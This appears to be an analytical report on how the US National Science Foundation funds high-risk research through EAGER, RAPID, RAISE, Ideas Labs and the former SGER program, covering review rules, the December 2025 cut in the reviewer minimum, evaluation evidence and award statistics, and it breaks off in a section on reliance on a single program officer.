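# NSF funding for high-risk research through EAGER, RAISE, Ideas Labs and the Convergence Accelerator

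## How NSF ordinarily reviews proposals and where it allows exceptions

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is an independent agency of the US government that Congress created in 1950 to promote the progress of science. It gives grants to universities and other organizations in most fields of science and engineering, and runs no laboratories of its own. It provides about a quarter of the federal money that universities get for basic research, according to its rulebook for applicants, the *Proposal & Award Policies & Procedures Guide (PAPPG)* (2024). Congress appropriated $8.826 billion for NSF for fiscal year 2025.

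NSF normally asks scientists outside the agency to assess a proposal before funding it, a step called external review. For a few kinds of award, it allows internal review, in which its own staff judge the proposal alone. These include EAGER (EArly-concept Grants for Exploratory Research), which funds small tests of untried ideas, and RAISE (Research Advanced by Interdisciplinary Science and Engineering), which makes larger awards for work that falls between NSF's programs. Ideas Labs and the Convergence Accelerator still use outside reviewers but change what they review and when. An Ideas Lab is a workshop where participants form teams and invent projects. The Convergence Accelerator funds teams in two phases, with a competitive pitch in between. Any of these routes could matter for a subject such as AI alignment (research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend),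 which may not fit a standing program.

How exceptional they are depends on the ordinary rule, and NSF loosened the ordinary rule in December 2025.

### From submission to decision

Suppose a university chemist has an idea that fits an existing NSF program. The university submits the chemist's proposal, with a project description of up to 15 pages, through the website Research.gov. NSF returns the proposal without review if it breaks NSF's formatting or content rules.

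A compliant proposal goes to a program officer, the NSF staff scientist who runs the program and recommends which proposals to fund. According to NSF's *Chapter III*, from the previous edition of the guide (23-1), the program officer reads the proposal and usually sends it to three to ten outside experts. Some are ad hoc reviewers, who write individual assessments, and others sit on a panel that discusses a batch of proposals. The chemist can suggest good reviewers and name people to avoid, but the program officer can ignore both lists.

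Reviewers apply two criteria, which the National Science Board, NSF's governing body, has approved. Intellectual merit is the potential to advance knowledge. Broader impacts is the potential to benefit society and to contribute to specific, desired outcomes for it. A proposal has to address both, and strength on one does not make up for silence on the other. Under each criterion reviewers consider the same five things:

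- how far the work could advance knowledge or benefit society;
- how far it explores creative, original or potentially transformative concepts;
- whether the plan is well reasoned and includes a way to assess success;
- how well qualified the team is;
- whether the team has adequate resources.

The reviews are advisory. The program officer weighs them and recommends a decision to the division director, who normally gives the final scientific approval. The program officer does not have to fund proposals in order of score. NSF's public outline of merit review lists other factors that may count, including a mix of approaches to the same question, the need to build capacity in a new area, and the potential for a transformational advance, "perhaps" at high risk.

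The proposal then moves to a grants office, which examines the budget and the university's finances and generally decides within 30 days. Only a grants officer can commit federal funds, so a university that starts hiring after an encouraging call from the program officer does so at its own risk. Whatever the outcome, the chemist receives the reviews with the reviewers' names removed, plus the panel's summary if a panel met.

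### The odds and the wait

In fiscal 2025 NSF evaluated 43,532 proposals and made 8,377 competitive awards, a funding rate of 19%. The rate was 28% in fiscal 2020 and 26% in fiscal 2021, when NSF made 11,344 awards, according to its *FY 2021 Merit Review Digest* (2023).

The average applicant in fiscal 2025 waited 6.49 months for a decision, up from 5.87 months the year before. NSF's *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan and FY 2025 Annual Performance Report* sets a target of six months for both 2026 and 2027.

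Awards fell again in fiscal 2026. 文 (2026), in *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少*, summarizing a report in *Nature*, put the likely total at about 6,100 new awards, 46% below the 2021 to 2024 average and the lowest since the early 1980s. If applications held at their 2025 level, the funding rate would be about 14%. The number fell partly because $1 billion of the $8.8 billion budget was held in a central account that the core programs could not use. It also fell partly because NSF, which used to pay for many grants in yearly installments, now mostly pays the whole sum at the start, so the same budget covers fewer new projects. An NSF spokesperson told *Nature* that the agency was concentrating on longer and larger awards. Nine days before the fiscal year ended, Quinn (2026), in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*, still reported far fewer grants than usual.

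### Why panels might disfavor risky work

Critics of external review usually complain that it favors safe projects. In a hypothetical case, three reviewers score two proposals from 1 to 5. The first gets 4, 4 and 4, for an average of 4.0. The second gets 5, 5 and 1, for an average of 3.7, because two reviewers think it could open a new field and the third thinks it cannot work. When a program can fund fewer than one proposal in five, that difference may well decide which proposal is funded. The lower the funding rate, the more a single skeptical reviewer can hurt a proposal's chances.

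The criteria may also put novel proposals at a disadvantage. Three of the five considerations (the plan, the team's qualifications and its resources) are easier to satisfy for someone extending an established line of work. A researcher with an untested method has less evidence to offer, and one who has just changed disciplines has a thinner record in the new one. A reviewer who applies the criteria conscientiously could therefore rate such a proposal lower without disliking novelty.

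NSF has partly conceded that its usual review panels may fail to recognize some interdisciplinary research. NSF's *Chapter II*, the part of the guide that covers proposal types, lists as one condition for a RAISE award that the likely discoveries lie at boundaries between disciplines and "may not be recognized through traditional review or co-review."

One reply is that reviewers are explicitly instructed to consider originality and transformative potential. A stronger one is that reviewers do not make the decision. A program officer who sees scores of 5, 5 and 1 can read the dissent, judge it mistaken and recommend the proposal anyway, and NSF names high-risk potential as a legitimate reason for doing so. A bias in the scores would therefore carry over to the awards only if program officers mostly defer to the scores, and the rules let them decide whether to do so.

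Both sides argue from NSF's review procedures. Their arguments make a bias against risk plausible for interdisciplinary work in particular, where NSF itself presumes one, but no one can estimate its size from them. Measuring it would require review scores for proposals whose novelty had been rated independently and, ideally, records of what became of the rejected ideas.

### The cut in outside reviews

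On December 1, 2025, NSF's Office of the Director sent staff a memorandum on merit review, which the University of Utah's *Changes to NSF Peer Review Process* (2025) reproduces. A 43-day government shutdown had just ended. NSF had a backlog of unreviewed proposals, canceled panels and a much smaller workforce, and it had to commit as much of its 2026 budget as possible by September 2026.

Until then, NSF's internal manual had required at least three reviews, or three reviewers, for any proposal that needed external review. A program officer could use fewer only with a written justification. The memo cut the minimum to two and dropped the justification requirement. It also allowed one of the two reviews to be internal in the "rare circumstances" when a search does not find enough outside reviewers. The program officer handling the proposal can write that internal review if he or she has the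 expertise and no conflict of interest.

The current minimum is two reviews, at least one of them from outside NSF. The public version of the rule, in NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025), is worded more loosely. The new sentence in the guide requires two reviewers and adds that NSF staff can review proposals internally, which a reader could take to cover both reviews. But NSF's explanation, directly above that sentence, allows for one internal review, as does the memo, and McKenzie (2026), in *FYI science policy briefs*, read the policy the same way. The notice took effect on December 8. COSSA's *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report*, from an association of social science societies, gives December 15, which seems to be a mistake.

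In fiscal 2025 NSF collected 197,242 reviews for its 43,532 proposals, or about four and a half each, well above the old minimum of three. Program officers could still collect that many, but the memo encourages them to schedule only as many reviews as they need to get two outside opinions.

Other parts of the memo may matter as much as the number. Program officers can now recommend an award based on the written reviews alone, without a panel discussion. They could already decline low-scoring proposals this way, and the memo strongly encourages them to do so more often. Panelists can no longer ask the panel to discuss a proposal that the program officer has set aside. This seems likely to hurt ideas that divide reviewers, because a panelist who saw promise in a proposal that colleagues had scored low could previously insist on discussing it. Applicants will also get less feedback, because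 most panel summaries should now be no longer than five sentences.

In the memo, NSF also tells staff to include both internal and external review as options in every new call for proposals meant for external review. It says that external review remains a hallmark of its process and that no one has to use the internal option where external review is more appropriate. Still, the stated purpose is to avoid calling on outside reviewers when the program officer can decide without them, which was roughly the definition of an exception before December 2025.

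It is hard to predict how cutting the number of reviewers from three to two will affect risky proposals. If each reviewer independently had a 50% chance of raising a fatal objection to a bold proposal and a 10% chance of raising one to a safe proposal, the cut would increase the bold proposal's chance of getting through from 12.5% to 25%, and the safe proposal's from 73% to 81%. On those invented numbers, the cut helps bold work more. Monmouth University expects the opposite. It advises applicants that fewer reviewers means less buffering from varied viewpoints, and that clarity and fit with the program will count for more than speculative potential. It offers no data, and the change is too recent for there to be much. NSF's technology directorate has defended the policy mainly on speed and workload, while promising to maintain rigor.

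Program officers' discretion still has limits. According to the memo's passage on conference grants, their award recommendations need the division director's agreement and a final sign-off from NSF's Chief Science Officer, to keep them in line with a presidential order on federal grantmaking. The Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology (FASEB) has objected to this kind of control. *FASEB Urges NSF to Revise Draft Financial Assistance Guidance* (Neely, 2026) reports that the federation wants peer review to remain the primary basis for awards, with senior leaders considering only legal eligibility and documented integrity concerns.

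Those comments concern a new rulebook that will replace the present guide in early 2027. For now, the rules in force are the 2024 edition and two supplements (NSF 2026), the first of which contains the two-review minimum. More changes are likely. In September 2026, the official running the agency promised a "portfolio approach" to grantmaking and improvements in how NSF evaluates science, with details to be announced later (Stone 2026, *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*).

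### The exceptions compared

An ordinary proposal now needs only one outside review, and proposals for EAGER, RAISE and RAPID (Rapid Response Research, for urgent data collection after events such as natural disasters) need none. The larger difference is that, for these three, the researcher must first send NSF a concept outline and can submit a proposal only after a program officer agrees by email. The person who will judge the proposal has therefore already expressed interest in the idea, whereas in the ordinary process the program officer makes a recommendation after the reviews come in. Program officers may still seek outside reviews for EAGER, RAISE and RAPID proposals, but must tell the applicant if they do.

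Small conferences have an exemption too. The December memo raised the ceiling for funding them without external review from $100,000 to $200,000.

The first supplement also raised the award limit for EAGER from $300,000 to $400,000 and for RAPID from $200,000 to $300,000, but left the RAISE limit unchanged. The table below omits the Convergence Accelerator because it is a program and not one of the guide's proposal types, so the guide gives no separate limits for it.

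| Instrument | Who judges | On what document | Maximum award | Maximum duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proposal | At least two reviewers, one of whom may be NSF staff; the program officer then recommends | Full proposal with a project description of up to 15 pages | Varies by program | Varies by program |
| RAPID | NSF staff; outside review optional | Concept outline, then a project description of up to 5 pages | $300,000 | 1 year |
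| EAGER | NSF staff; outside review optional | Concept outline, then a project description of up to 8 pages | $400,000 | 2 years |
| RAISE | NSF staff, after at least two program officers have considered the outline; outside review optional | Concept outline, then a full proposal | $1,000,000 | 5 years |
| Ideas Lab | Expert panels advise on participants and on project ideas; program officers choose which ideas to invite; staff, panelists and, where appropriate, other outside reviewers assess the proposals | Two-page application to attend, then a full proposal by invitation | No general limit in the guide | No general limit in the guide |

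## Small Grants for Exploratory Research, 1990 to 2008

In fiscal 1990, Small Grants for Exploratory Research (SGER, known in the agency as "sugar") first let program officers throughout NSF fund untested ideas without external review. EAGER and RAPID replaced SGER in January 2009. Advocates of small, fast grants still cite an evaluation of SGER as evidence that such grants work.

### Origins

In 1980 a task force of NSF's Advisory Council looked at creative proposals that had a high risk of failure, as NSF historian Marc Rothenberg recounts in Robohub's *Funding high risk proposals at the National Science Foundation* (2013). The task force thought such proposals struggled to get funding because peer reviewers were conservative and program officers were reluctant to back projects likely to fail when they lacked the money for ones likely to succeed. Its recommendations were mostly to encourage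 program officers to use their discretion, and NSF adopted none of them at the time.

In the mid-1980s, NSF's engineering directorate began a pilot called Expedited Awards for Novel Research, which awarded grants without peer review. The directorate's head, Nam Suh, thought that a few failed grants were unavoidable when funding innovative work. In January 1989 NSF's director, Erich Bloch, asked for an evaluation of the pilot. According to Wagner and Alexander's *Evaluating transformative research programmes* (2013), a brief assessment concluded that the projects would have done badly in peer review, often because their ideas were not yet developed or tested enough. An outside panel recommended a similar mechanism for the whole agency, and Bloch authorized SGER that August.

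Pennisi, in *New NSF Program Supports Exploratory Research*, gave Richard Condit as an example of the kind of applicant NSF had in mind. Condit, a forest biologist at Princeton, wanted to study how trees in tropical forests are related. NSF told him the idea was great but rejected it because he could not prove his approach would work.

### What the rules allowed

Every program officer could use SGER, which had no budget of its own. Seiken explained in *NSF Program Attempts To Address Concerns Of Peer Review Critics* that the money came from the program making the award. Applications were two to five pages long and could cite no more than five of the applicant's publications or other research products. The grants were not renewable.

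The guidelines covered five kinds of work:

- preliminary work on untested and novel ideas;
- ventures into emerging research areas;
- new expertise or approaches applied to an established topic;
- urgent work, such as collecting data after a disaster;
- similar efforts likely to lead to rapid advances.

After 2004 NSF changed the second item to "emerging and potentially transformative" areas, according to *The Promise and Perils of Transformative Research*.

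Applicants usually talked to a program officer before they wrote anything. Sometimes the program officer proposed the grant, typically after seeing a promising component in an ordinary proposal that a panel had declined or would probably decline. Because these conversations screened out most unsuitable ideas, award rates were high. By NSF's count, they rose from 69% in fiscal 1993 to 86% in fiscal 2000. In fiscal 2005 the rate was about 77%, compared with 23% for NSF as a whole.

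The maximum grant started at $50,000 for one year. It later rose to $100,000, and on October 1, 2003 to $200,000, normally for one year and at most for two, according to ARCUS's *NSF Revises Grant Proposal Guide October 1, 2003* (2003). Wagner and Alexander write that the maximum rose from $200,000 to $400,000. That looks like a mistake, because NSF's merit review report for fiscal 2007 (2008) still gave it as $200,000.

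A second limit applied to programs. A program officer could commit up to 5% of the program's annual budget to SGER awards.

### The evaluation by Wagner and Alexander

NSF paid SRI International, a nonprofit research company, about $560,000 to study SGER. Caroline Wagner and Jeffrey Alexander led the work between 2007 and 2009 and published their article in the journal *Research Evaluation* in 2013. They counted 4,972 awards worth $284 million, an average of about $57,000, although they give the average as $54,000. They place the end of SGER in fiscal 2006, although NSF made another 410 awards in fiscal 2007.

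The team interviewed 20 NSF program officers, surveyed grant holders online in 2008, and examined publications, citations and patents. Wagner and Alexander describe a survey of more than 4,000 grantees with an 80% response rate. NSF's *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submissions*, filed before the survey, lists 3,778 researchers who had received awards and 580 who had applied since 2002 and never received one. Wagner and Alexander's figure therefore probably includes the unsuccessful applicants.

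Of the grant holders who answered, 53% said they had developed new techniques, tools or instruments, and 35% said they had added to knowledge on a topic of public interest, such as climate or disasters. Few students received training because the grants were too short to recruit them. About a quarter of grant holders said an extremely important reason for applying was fear that a review panel would see their idea as too risky, too new, too controversial or at odds with accepted thinking.

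Two-thirds of the researchers surveyed had used their results as the basis for an ordinary proposal, or planned to. Of those known to have submitted one, 73% had won an award, 18% had been turned down and 9% were still waiting. The 73% can't be compared directly with NSF's usual funding rate of about a quarter of proposals, because it counts researchers who had success with *any* of their follow-up proposals, at NSF or elsewhere, according to the questionnaire in SRI International's *Survey Instruments*. Someone who submits four proposals, each with an independent 26% chance, has a 70% chance of winning at least one award.

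The evaluation's best-known result is that "more than 10%" of projects led to transformative research. Wagner and Alexander describe five cases:

- In the early 1990s, two researchers began exploring whether a tiny pore could detect genetic material. The idea was still untried in 1994, and when the lead researcher applied for an SGER grant, no refereed paper had suggested using such pores to sequence DNA. The project went on to show that a membrane with these pores could detect DNA and RNA and measure the length of the strands, and an active field grew out of the work.
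- A bee researcher suspected that gene expression in the brain affected behavior in the colony, but had no experimental basis for the idea and no access to genomics technology. The grant paid for the first steps, and the results helped to found the field of sociogenomics.
- Several grants in 1996 and 1997 supported computing with DNA molecules. One recipient did not pursue his findings, but others built a research community around them.
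- Two psychologists used virtual reality to study how people respond to threats, and their method spread to other fields.
- A cell biologist borrowed a microscopy technique from physics to watch molecules cross cell membranes.

Wagner and Alexander draw practical advice from cases like these. The most fruitful projects came out of discussions between a researcher and a knowledgeable program officer. Many borrowed a method from another discipline, and several went to mid-career researchers changing direction. The advice may be good, but the team chose its cases because they had succeeded and did not check how often the same features appeared among unsuccessful grants.

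They do not report what share of projects failed, and they consider the ratio of good to bad outcomes in a program like this "beyond quantification". They do mention grant holders who learned that an idea was infeasible, and they count this as useful knowledge. But they define high-risk research as work with a high probability of failing, or at least of producing nothing publishable, and the questionnaire asked whether each project had led to a peer-reviewed publication. They could have given a rough failure rate by reporting how many had not.

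### How much weight the 10% can bear

Wagner and Alexander do not explain how they arrived at the 10% figure. In the closest questionnaire item, grant holders answered "yes", "maybe, not sure" or "no" to whether their idea, "including subsequent work done by other people", had resulted in anything transformative. If this was the source, the figure is mainly researchers' opinion of their own ideas, up to 18 years after the grant. The team checked some projects against citations and other records, but it started from those that the researcher or the program officer had already marked as promising.

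It is also unclear what kind of success the 10% figure counts. Before the study, the team expected about 10% of projects to have significant outcomes and 1% to have spectacular ones. In their discussion, Wagner and Alexander equate the "more than 10%" with spectacular success, meaning the creation of new fields. Grants averaging less than $60,000 would then have created about 500 new fields, which is very hard to believe. If the figure covers significant outcomes more generally, it is plausible, but it is also roughly what the team expected.

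The citation evidence has similar problems. The team sampled at random, but only from projects whose researchers had reported that the work was highly cited. The table of examples covers seven papers, with 38 to 342 citations each, and also counts citations to the papers that cited them. These "second-generation" citations total about 33,000, and two of the seven papers account for 80% of them. The measure is very sensitive to luck, since a paper mentioned once in passing in a famous review is credited with all of the review's citations. Wagner and Alexander do not compare the seven with ordinary papers of the same age and field.

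The study's most serious weakness is its lack of a comparison group. One of its two main questions was whether SGER projects produced transformative results at a different rate from ordinary NSF grants, but the survey did not include ordinary grant holders. If 10% of ordinary grant holders would also have claimed a transformative result, SGER did no better. Wagner and Alexander instead compare their figure with one from a 2007 National Academies report, which suggested that about 3% of research projects might be expected to have transformative results. Nobody had used SRI's questions to measure whether that expectation was right.

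The article argues that a controlled design was impossible because no control group existed. The grants had already been made, so no one could have randomized them, and NSF's *Collections of Information Employing Statistical Methods* acknowledged in advance that the study would be correlational and would not support causal conclusions. Weaker comparisons were still possible. SRI planned to survey the 580 unsuccessful applicants, and it asked grant holders whether they would have done the same research without the award. The article gives no results for either comparison. The survey also asked grant holders whether ordinary review had already declined a version of their idea, but the article does not report how many said yes.

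Evaluators have compared similar schemes with ordinary grants. Technopolis' *Evaluation of the ESRC Transformative Research Scheme* had senior academics judge the British program's outputs alongside those of standard grants, without knowing which was which. STPI compared recipients of a National Institutes of Health award for new investigators with researchers who had ordinary grants.

The study is therefore good evidence that SGER seeded some important research, but it provides little basis for trusting any particular success rate. A later policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) nevertheless cites the 10% figure as showing that SGER was "wildly effective".

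### The unspent allowance

The finding that NSF barely used SGER is much more solid, because it comes from the agency's own accounts.

| Fiscal year | Awards | Total | Share of NSF obligations | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 382 | $29.5 million | 0.5% | $77,209 |
| 2005 | 387 | $27.0 million | 0.5% | $69,716 |
| 2006 | 472 | $40.0 million | 0.7% | $84,794 |
| 2007 | 410 | $34.8 million | 0.6% | $84,952 |

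The share had been about 0.6% in fiscal 2000 as well. Programs were spending roughly an eighth of what they were allowed to.

A program with a budget of $20 million could spend up to 5% of it, or $1 million a year, on SGER awards. At the 2007 rate of 0.6%, it would have spent $120,000. With awards averaging $85,000, that was enough for one grant, while the 5% limit allowed eleven.

Even these figures overstate the spending on speculative ideas, because some of the money went to urgent data collection. NSF attributed much of the 2006 increase in proposals to Hurricane Katrina. Wagner and Alexander reported that urgent work made up less than 5% of SGER grants in every year, but they found 220 grants with "Katrina" in the title. NSF made 1,269 SGER awards in fiscal 2005, 2006 and 2007 combined, so the Katrina grants would have been about 17% of them.

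The National Science Board wrote in *Enhancing Support of Transformative Research at the National Science Foundation* (2007) that it was unclear why program officers left so much money unspent. It suggested four possible reasons: the two-year limit, the cap on award size, a shortage of transformative proposals, and pressure from the many highly rated proposals that NSF could not afford to fund. The Board also thought program officers were short of time, since proposal numbers had risen by almost 50% since 2001 with almost no increase in administrative capacity. Wagner and Alexander suspect that NSF did not reward staff for taking risks.

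The cap on award size seems the least convincing of these. NSF doubled it in October 2003, and the share spent in the next two fiscal years was only 0.5%. The average award stayed below half of the new maximum, so the cap cannot have constrained most projects.

Directorates also differed in how much they spent on SGER grants. The computing directorate raised its share from 0.6% in 2004 to 2.7% in 2007, when it funded all 136 of the SGER proposals it recorded. Biology spent 0.4% that year, and mathematics and physical sciences spent 0.3%. All three had the same limits on grant size and duration, so most of the difference must come from something else, such as staff habits, managers' attitudes or the ideas researchers proposed.

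Competition with ordinary proposals probably mattered a good deal. NSF declined more than $2 billion of highly rated proposals in fiscal 2004. If an ordinary grant in the $20 million program cost $400,000, a program officer who used the full SGER allowance would have had to turn down about two proposals with excellent reviews to fund ten or so ideas that no outside expert had seen. The 1980 task force had described much the same reluctance. SGER removed outside reviewers from the decision, but program officers still faced this trade-off.

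The 5% was, however, a ceiling and not a target, and many of the NSF staff whom SRI interviewed thought that ordinary review already allowed sensibly for risk. If so, program officers may have used SGER about as often as they needed it. The spending figures alone cannot settle this, because the high award rates leave out researchers whom program officers had discouraged from applying.

### The Board's report and the split

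The National Science Board set up a task force on transformative research in December 2004, after an earlier group concluded that NSF might be missing opportunities to fund it. The task force held three workshops with scientists, NSF staff, companies and private foundations. The resulting May 2007 report defined transformative research as work driven by ideas that could radically change the understanding of an important concept or create a new paradigm or field.

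The Board's main worry was that researchers were not sending NSF their boldest ideas. Most of the investigators it interviewed thought the agency was hostile to proposals that challenged accepted thinking, and the Board called this perception the "fundamental bottleneck". It also thought that such work fared poorly when experts invested in the current paradigm dominated the reviews, or when money was tight. SGER had the right flexibility and message, in the Board's view, but programs underused it and often used it for other things, such as research after natural disasters. (The Board put the unused potential too high. It gave 5% of program funds as $590 million, but if $29.5 million was 0.5%, as it also stated, then 5% was $295 million.)

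The report offers limited evidence for its conclusions. It relies mostly on workshops, interviews and examples, and does not estimate how many good ideas NSF had missed. Its longest example is Charles Townes, who invented the maser, the forerunner of the laser. Two senior colleagues, both Nobel laureates, told him to stop wasting money on the project, and about two months later the maser worked. The story shows that eminent experts can be wrong about a project, but it does not show a grant agency turning down a great idea, because Townes already had his funding.

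NSF replied in 2007 that most proposers in a recent survey thought it already welcomed transformative research and strongly preferred it to other funders for such ideas. This does not really answer the Board, since a survey of proposers would have missed people who had decided not to apply.

The Board called for a separate Transformative Research Initiative that would cover every field and make larger and longer awards, and it left ordinary merit review unchanged. Researchers would be the first to judge whether their own proposals were transformative. In SRI's later study, Wagner and Alexander concluded that NSF could not rely on applicants to recognize transformative work in advance, and that program officers had to use their own judgment.

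NSF chose to spread the effort across its existing programs. It added "potentially transformative concepts" to the intellectual merit criterion, as eCALS's *NSF updates* reported, and began training new program officers to support such work. It also replaced SGER, effective January 5, 2009. Morgan (2008) told researchers at the University of California, Riverside about the change in October 2008 in *NSF Issues Revised Version of the Proposal & Award Policies & Procedures*.

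NSF's *GPG Summary of Significant Changes* describes SGER's two replacements. RAPID funded urgent work with up to $200,000 for one year, and EAGER funded speculative work with up to $300,000 for two years. Both required only internal review. The notice gives no reason for the split, but Rothenberg traces it to the Board's work and to an NSF staff task force on the same subject. The split addressed the Board's complaint that disaster research was using an instrument meant for new ideas, and grants made after a hurricane would no longer inflate the figures for exploratory research. The higher ceiling probably mattered less, because the average SGER award was less than half the old ceiling.

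## EAGER awards approved by program officers

EAGER, which succeeded SGER for speculative work, funds early research on untested but potentially transformative ideas. According to NSF's *FY 2016 Report on the NSF's Merit Review Process* (2017), such work can be "high-risk/high-payoff" because, for example, it takes a radically different approach or applies expertise that is new to the problem.

Under NSF's proposal guide, researchers should not use EAGER for projects that would suit an ordinary proposal, so an idea must be both risky and hard to handle through existing programs.

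### From first contact to renewal

An entomologist might think that buried fiber-optic cables could pick up the vibrations of burrowing insects. If she is right, researchers could use telephone cables to monitor soil life across whole regions. But she has no data, has never worked with fiber optics, and can't tell whether the idea belongs with biology, geosciences or engineering.

A researcher begins by contacting a program officer whose field seems close to the project, usually with a short email and then a call. The officer might say that an ordinary program would take the project, that another group has already tried it, or that there is no money for it this year. Many ideas probably go no further than this conversation.

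If the officer is interested, the researcher writes a concept outline. BYU, a university in Utah, tells its researchers that the outline lists the people involved, the parts of NSF that might be interested, a title and keywords, then briefly describes the idea and how it meets any special criteria. According to *Chapter I* of NSF's guide, which covers the steps before submission, the description may also include the researcher's general approach, how she would use the money, and how the work meets the two merit review criteria. She sends the outline by email or through ProSPCT, an NSF website. NSF uses it to check that the idea suits the type of award, which spares everyone the work of a full proposal that doesn't.

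NSF then emails the researcher to say whether she may submit a full proposal. It calls a favorable email a "Program Officer Concurrence Email" and returns any EAGER proposal that arrives without one. Receiving this email does not guarantee an award.

Her project description can run to eight pages, about half the usual length. She has to explain why the work suits EAGER and why it does not fit an existing program, which means presenting the idea as promising enough to fund but too undeveloped for the usual route. It helps to be specific about what she doesn't know. She might write that no one has recorded an insect on a buried cable, that the signal may be too faint, and that six months of recordings in one field would settle the question. She also needs to include enough detail. Since December 2025, NSF has explicitly been able to return a proposal without review if it contains too little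 for reviewers to assess.

The program officer judges the proposal by the same two criteria as any other NSF proposal. The officer can consult outside experts, and might well do so here, since few biologists know much about fiber-optic sensing. After that, the proposal goes through the usual steps.

An EAGER award can provide up to $400,000 over two years, including indirect costs, which are the overhead a university charges for buildings and administration. If the university adds 55% to direct costs, a maximum award leaves about $258,000 for the research. The previous limit of $300,000 was set in 2009. US consumer prices have risen by roughly half since then, so the new maximum buys somewhat less than the old one originally did. Most researchers can also expect less than the maximum, because NSF wants each award to match the project's scope and be comparable to grants in similar areas.

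If the cables do pick up beetles, the researcher can't continue the work by asking the same program officer for another EAGER. NSF renews the funding only through a proposal that goes through full external review, so a project can skip outside reviewers only once. SGER grants could not be renewed at all. By the time of the external review, she should have the preliminary data she lacked at the start, when her proposal would have failed without it.

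RAPID works in much the same way but funds urgent research where the data, facilities or equipment may soon be unavailable, such as fieldwork after an earthquake. It offers up to $300,000 for one year. The idea behind a RAPID project can be entirely conventional. The number of awards varies with events. NSF made 142 in fiscal 2019, 869 in fiscal 2020, after it invited proposals on COVID-19, and 118 in fiscal 2021. RAPIDs made up 9% of research awards in fiscal 2020, compared with an average of 2%, according to NSF's *FY 2020 Merit Review Digest*.

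### The number and size of awards

NSF counts EAGER proposals and awards each year in its merit review reports. The dollar figures below stop at fiscal 2016 because NSF's digest for fiscal 2021 lists proposals and awards but not amounts.

| Fiscal year | Proposals | Awards | Success rate | Total awarded | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 360 | 341 | 95% | $49.3 million | $145,000 |
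| 2012 | 519 | 472 | 91% | $70.3 million | $149,000 |
| 2013 | 441 | 399 | 90% | $64.2 million | $161,000 |
| 2014 | 537 | 462 | 86% | $85.0 million | $184,000 |
| 2015 | 743 | 585 | 79% | $103.0 million | $176,000 |
| 2016 | 765 | 518 | 68% | $90.7 million | $175,000 |
| 2017 | 681 | 493 | 72% | – | – |
| 2018 | 666 | 498 | 75% | – | – |
| 2019 | 454 | 323 | 71% | – | – |
| 2020 | 510 | 427 | 84% | – | – |
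| 2021 | 375 | 283 | 75% | – | – |

NSF has published more recent figures than these. *NSF Evaluations and Studies* lists digests for each year up to fiscal 2024, the last published in September 2026.

EAGER grew quickly at first. In fiscal 2015 it accounted for 1.4% of the money NSF committed, more than twice SGER's share in 2007, even though SGER had also covered urgent work. It had shrunk by fiscal 2021, when NSF made 283 EAGER awards, fewer than half as many as in 2015. Over the same period, EAGER's share of NSF's new competitive awards fell from 4.9% to 2.5%.

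Arden Bement, NSF's director when EAGER began, urged program officers to spend up to 5% of their budgets on EAGER and RAPID, according to Lang (2024), in *Small, Fast Grants at the National Science Foundation*. Lang runs a nonprofit that makes small research grants, and he wants government agencies to make more of them. He found that EAGER and RAPID together stayed below 3% of NSF's budget even in 2020, when RAPID awards peaked. Spending less than 5% broke no rule, since that figure was a maximum, and programs had left most of the same allowance unspent under SGER.

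Between fiscal 2017 and 2021, the annual number of EAGER awards fell by 210. Over 90% of the drop came from the engineering directorate, which made 123 fewer awards, and the computing directorate, which made 70 fewer. Those two directorates had been EAGER's heaviest users. In fiscal 2016, the computing directorate put 3.6% of its money into EAGERs, nine times the share in mathematics and physical sciences or in geosciences.

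It isn't clear why the two directorates cut back. Ordinary proposals may have become more convenient, because NSF has dropped submission deadlines in a growing number of programs, and a researcher who can submit a normal proposal at any time has less need of a special route. Engineering partly fits this explanation. Its total proposals fell by 31% between fiscal 2018 and 2019, as tends to happen when deadlines are removed, and its EAGER proposals fell by half. But its total proposals then recovered to 11,325 in fiscal 2021, while its EAGER proposals fell again, to 54, so there must have been another cause as well, perhaps a change in what managers encouraged.

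The average award also varied by field. In fiscal 2016 it was $260,000 in biology, close to the $300,000 limit, and $115,000 in geosciences. The higher limit introduced in December 2025 will therefore probably matter to biologists but make little difference in fields where researchers asked for much less than the old limit.

### Why the success rate is misleading

NSF funded 75% of EAGER proposals in fiscal 2021, compared with 26% of all NSF proposals. The EAGER rate covers only people whom a program officer had already encouraged to apply, because NSF leaves concept outlines out of its proposal counts. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that EAGER grants are easy to get.

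Suppose 100 researchers approach program officers with untested ideas. The officers discourage 50 of them in the first conversation and turn down 30 more after reading their outlines. The remaining 20 submit proposals, and 16 win awards. The published success rate would be 80%, but only 16% of the people who tried would get any money, slightly less than the 19% success rate for ordinary proposals in fiscal 2025. Calculating the real percentage would require a count of outlines and informal approaches, and many of the approaches probably leave no record beyond an email. Even at 16%, EAGER might be the better choice for some researchers, since most of those who failed would have spent only an afternoon on it, rather than the weeks it takes to write a full proposal.

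The success rate can rise even as a directorate funds fewer untested ideas. In fiscal 2017 the computing directorate funded 129 of the 239 EAGER proposals it received, or 54%. In fiscal 2021 it funded 59 of 64, or 92%. Engineering's rate rose from 59% in fiscal 2018 to 98% in fiscal 2021, while its awards fell from 153 to 53. Most likely, program officers began turning people away earlier, or researchers heard there was little money and did not ask.

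The 75% funding rate for fiscal 2021 also averages two groups with very different rates. Six directorates, covering biology, computing, education, engineering, geosciences, and mathematics and physical sciences, funded 248 of their 263 proposals, or 94%. Subtracting these from the NSF total leaves 35 awards from 112 proposals, or 31%, for the social sciences directorate and the Office of the Director. The second group may have invited many more people to apply than it could fund.

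The published award rate is useful mainly to researchers who already have a program officer's concurrence email. They are likely to receive an award in most directorates, so the eight-page project description is probably worth writing.

### Relying on one program officer

Speed is the most obvious benefit of internal review. Proposals usually wait more than six months, much of it spent finding reviewers, waiting for them and convening panels, and an EAGER can skip all of this. During the pandemic, NSF showed how quickly it can work with internal review by handling 957 RAPID proposals in one fiscal year, about five times as many as the year before. EAGER proposals are harder to judge, since urgency doesn't settle whether an idea makes sense, but the paperwork is similar.

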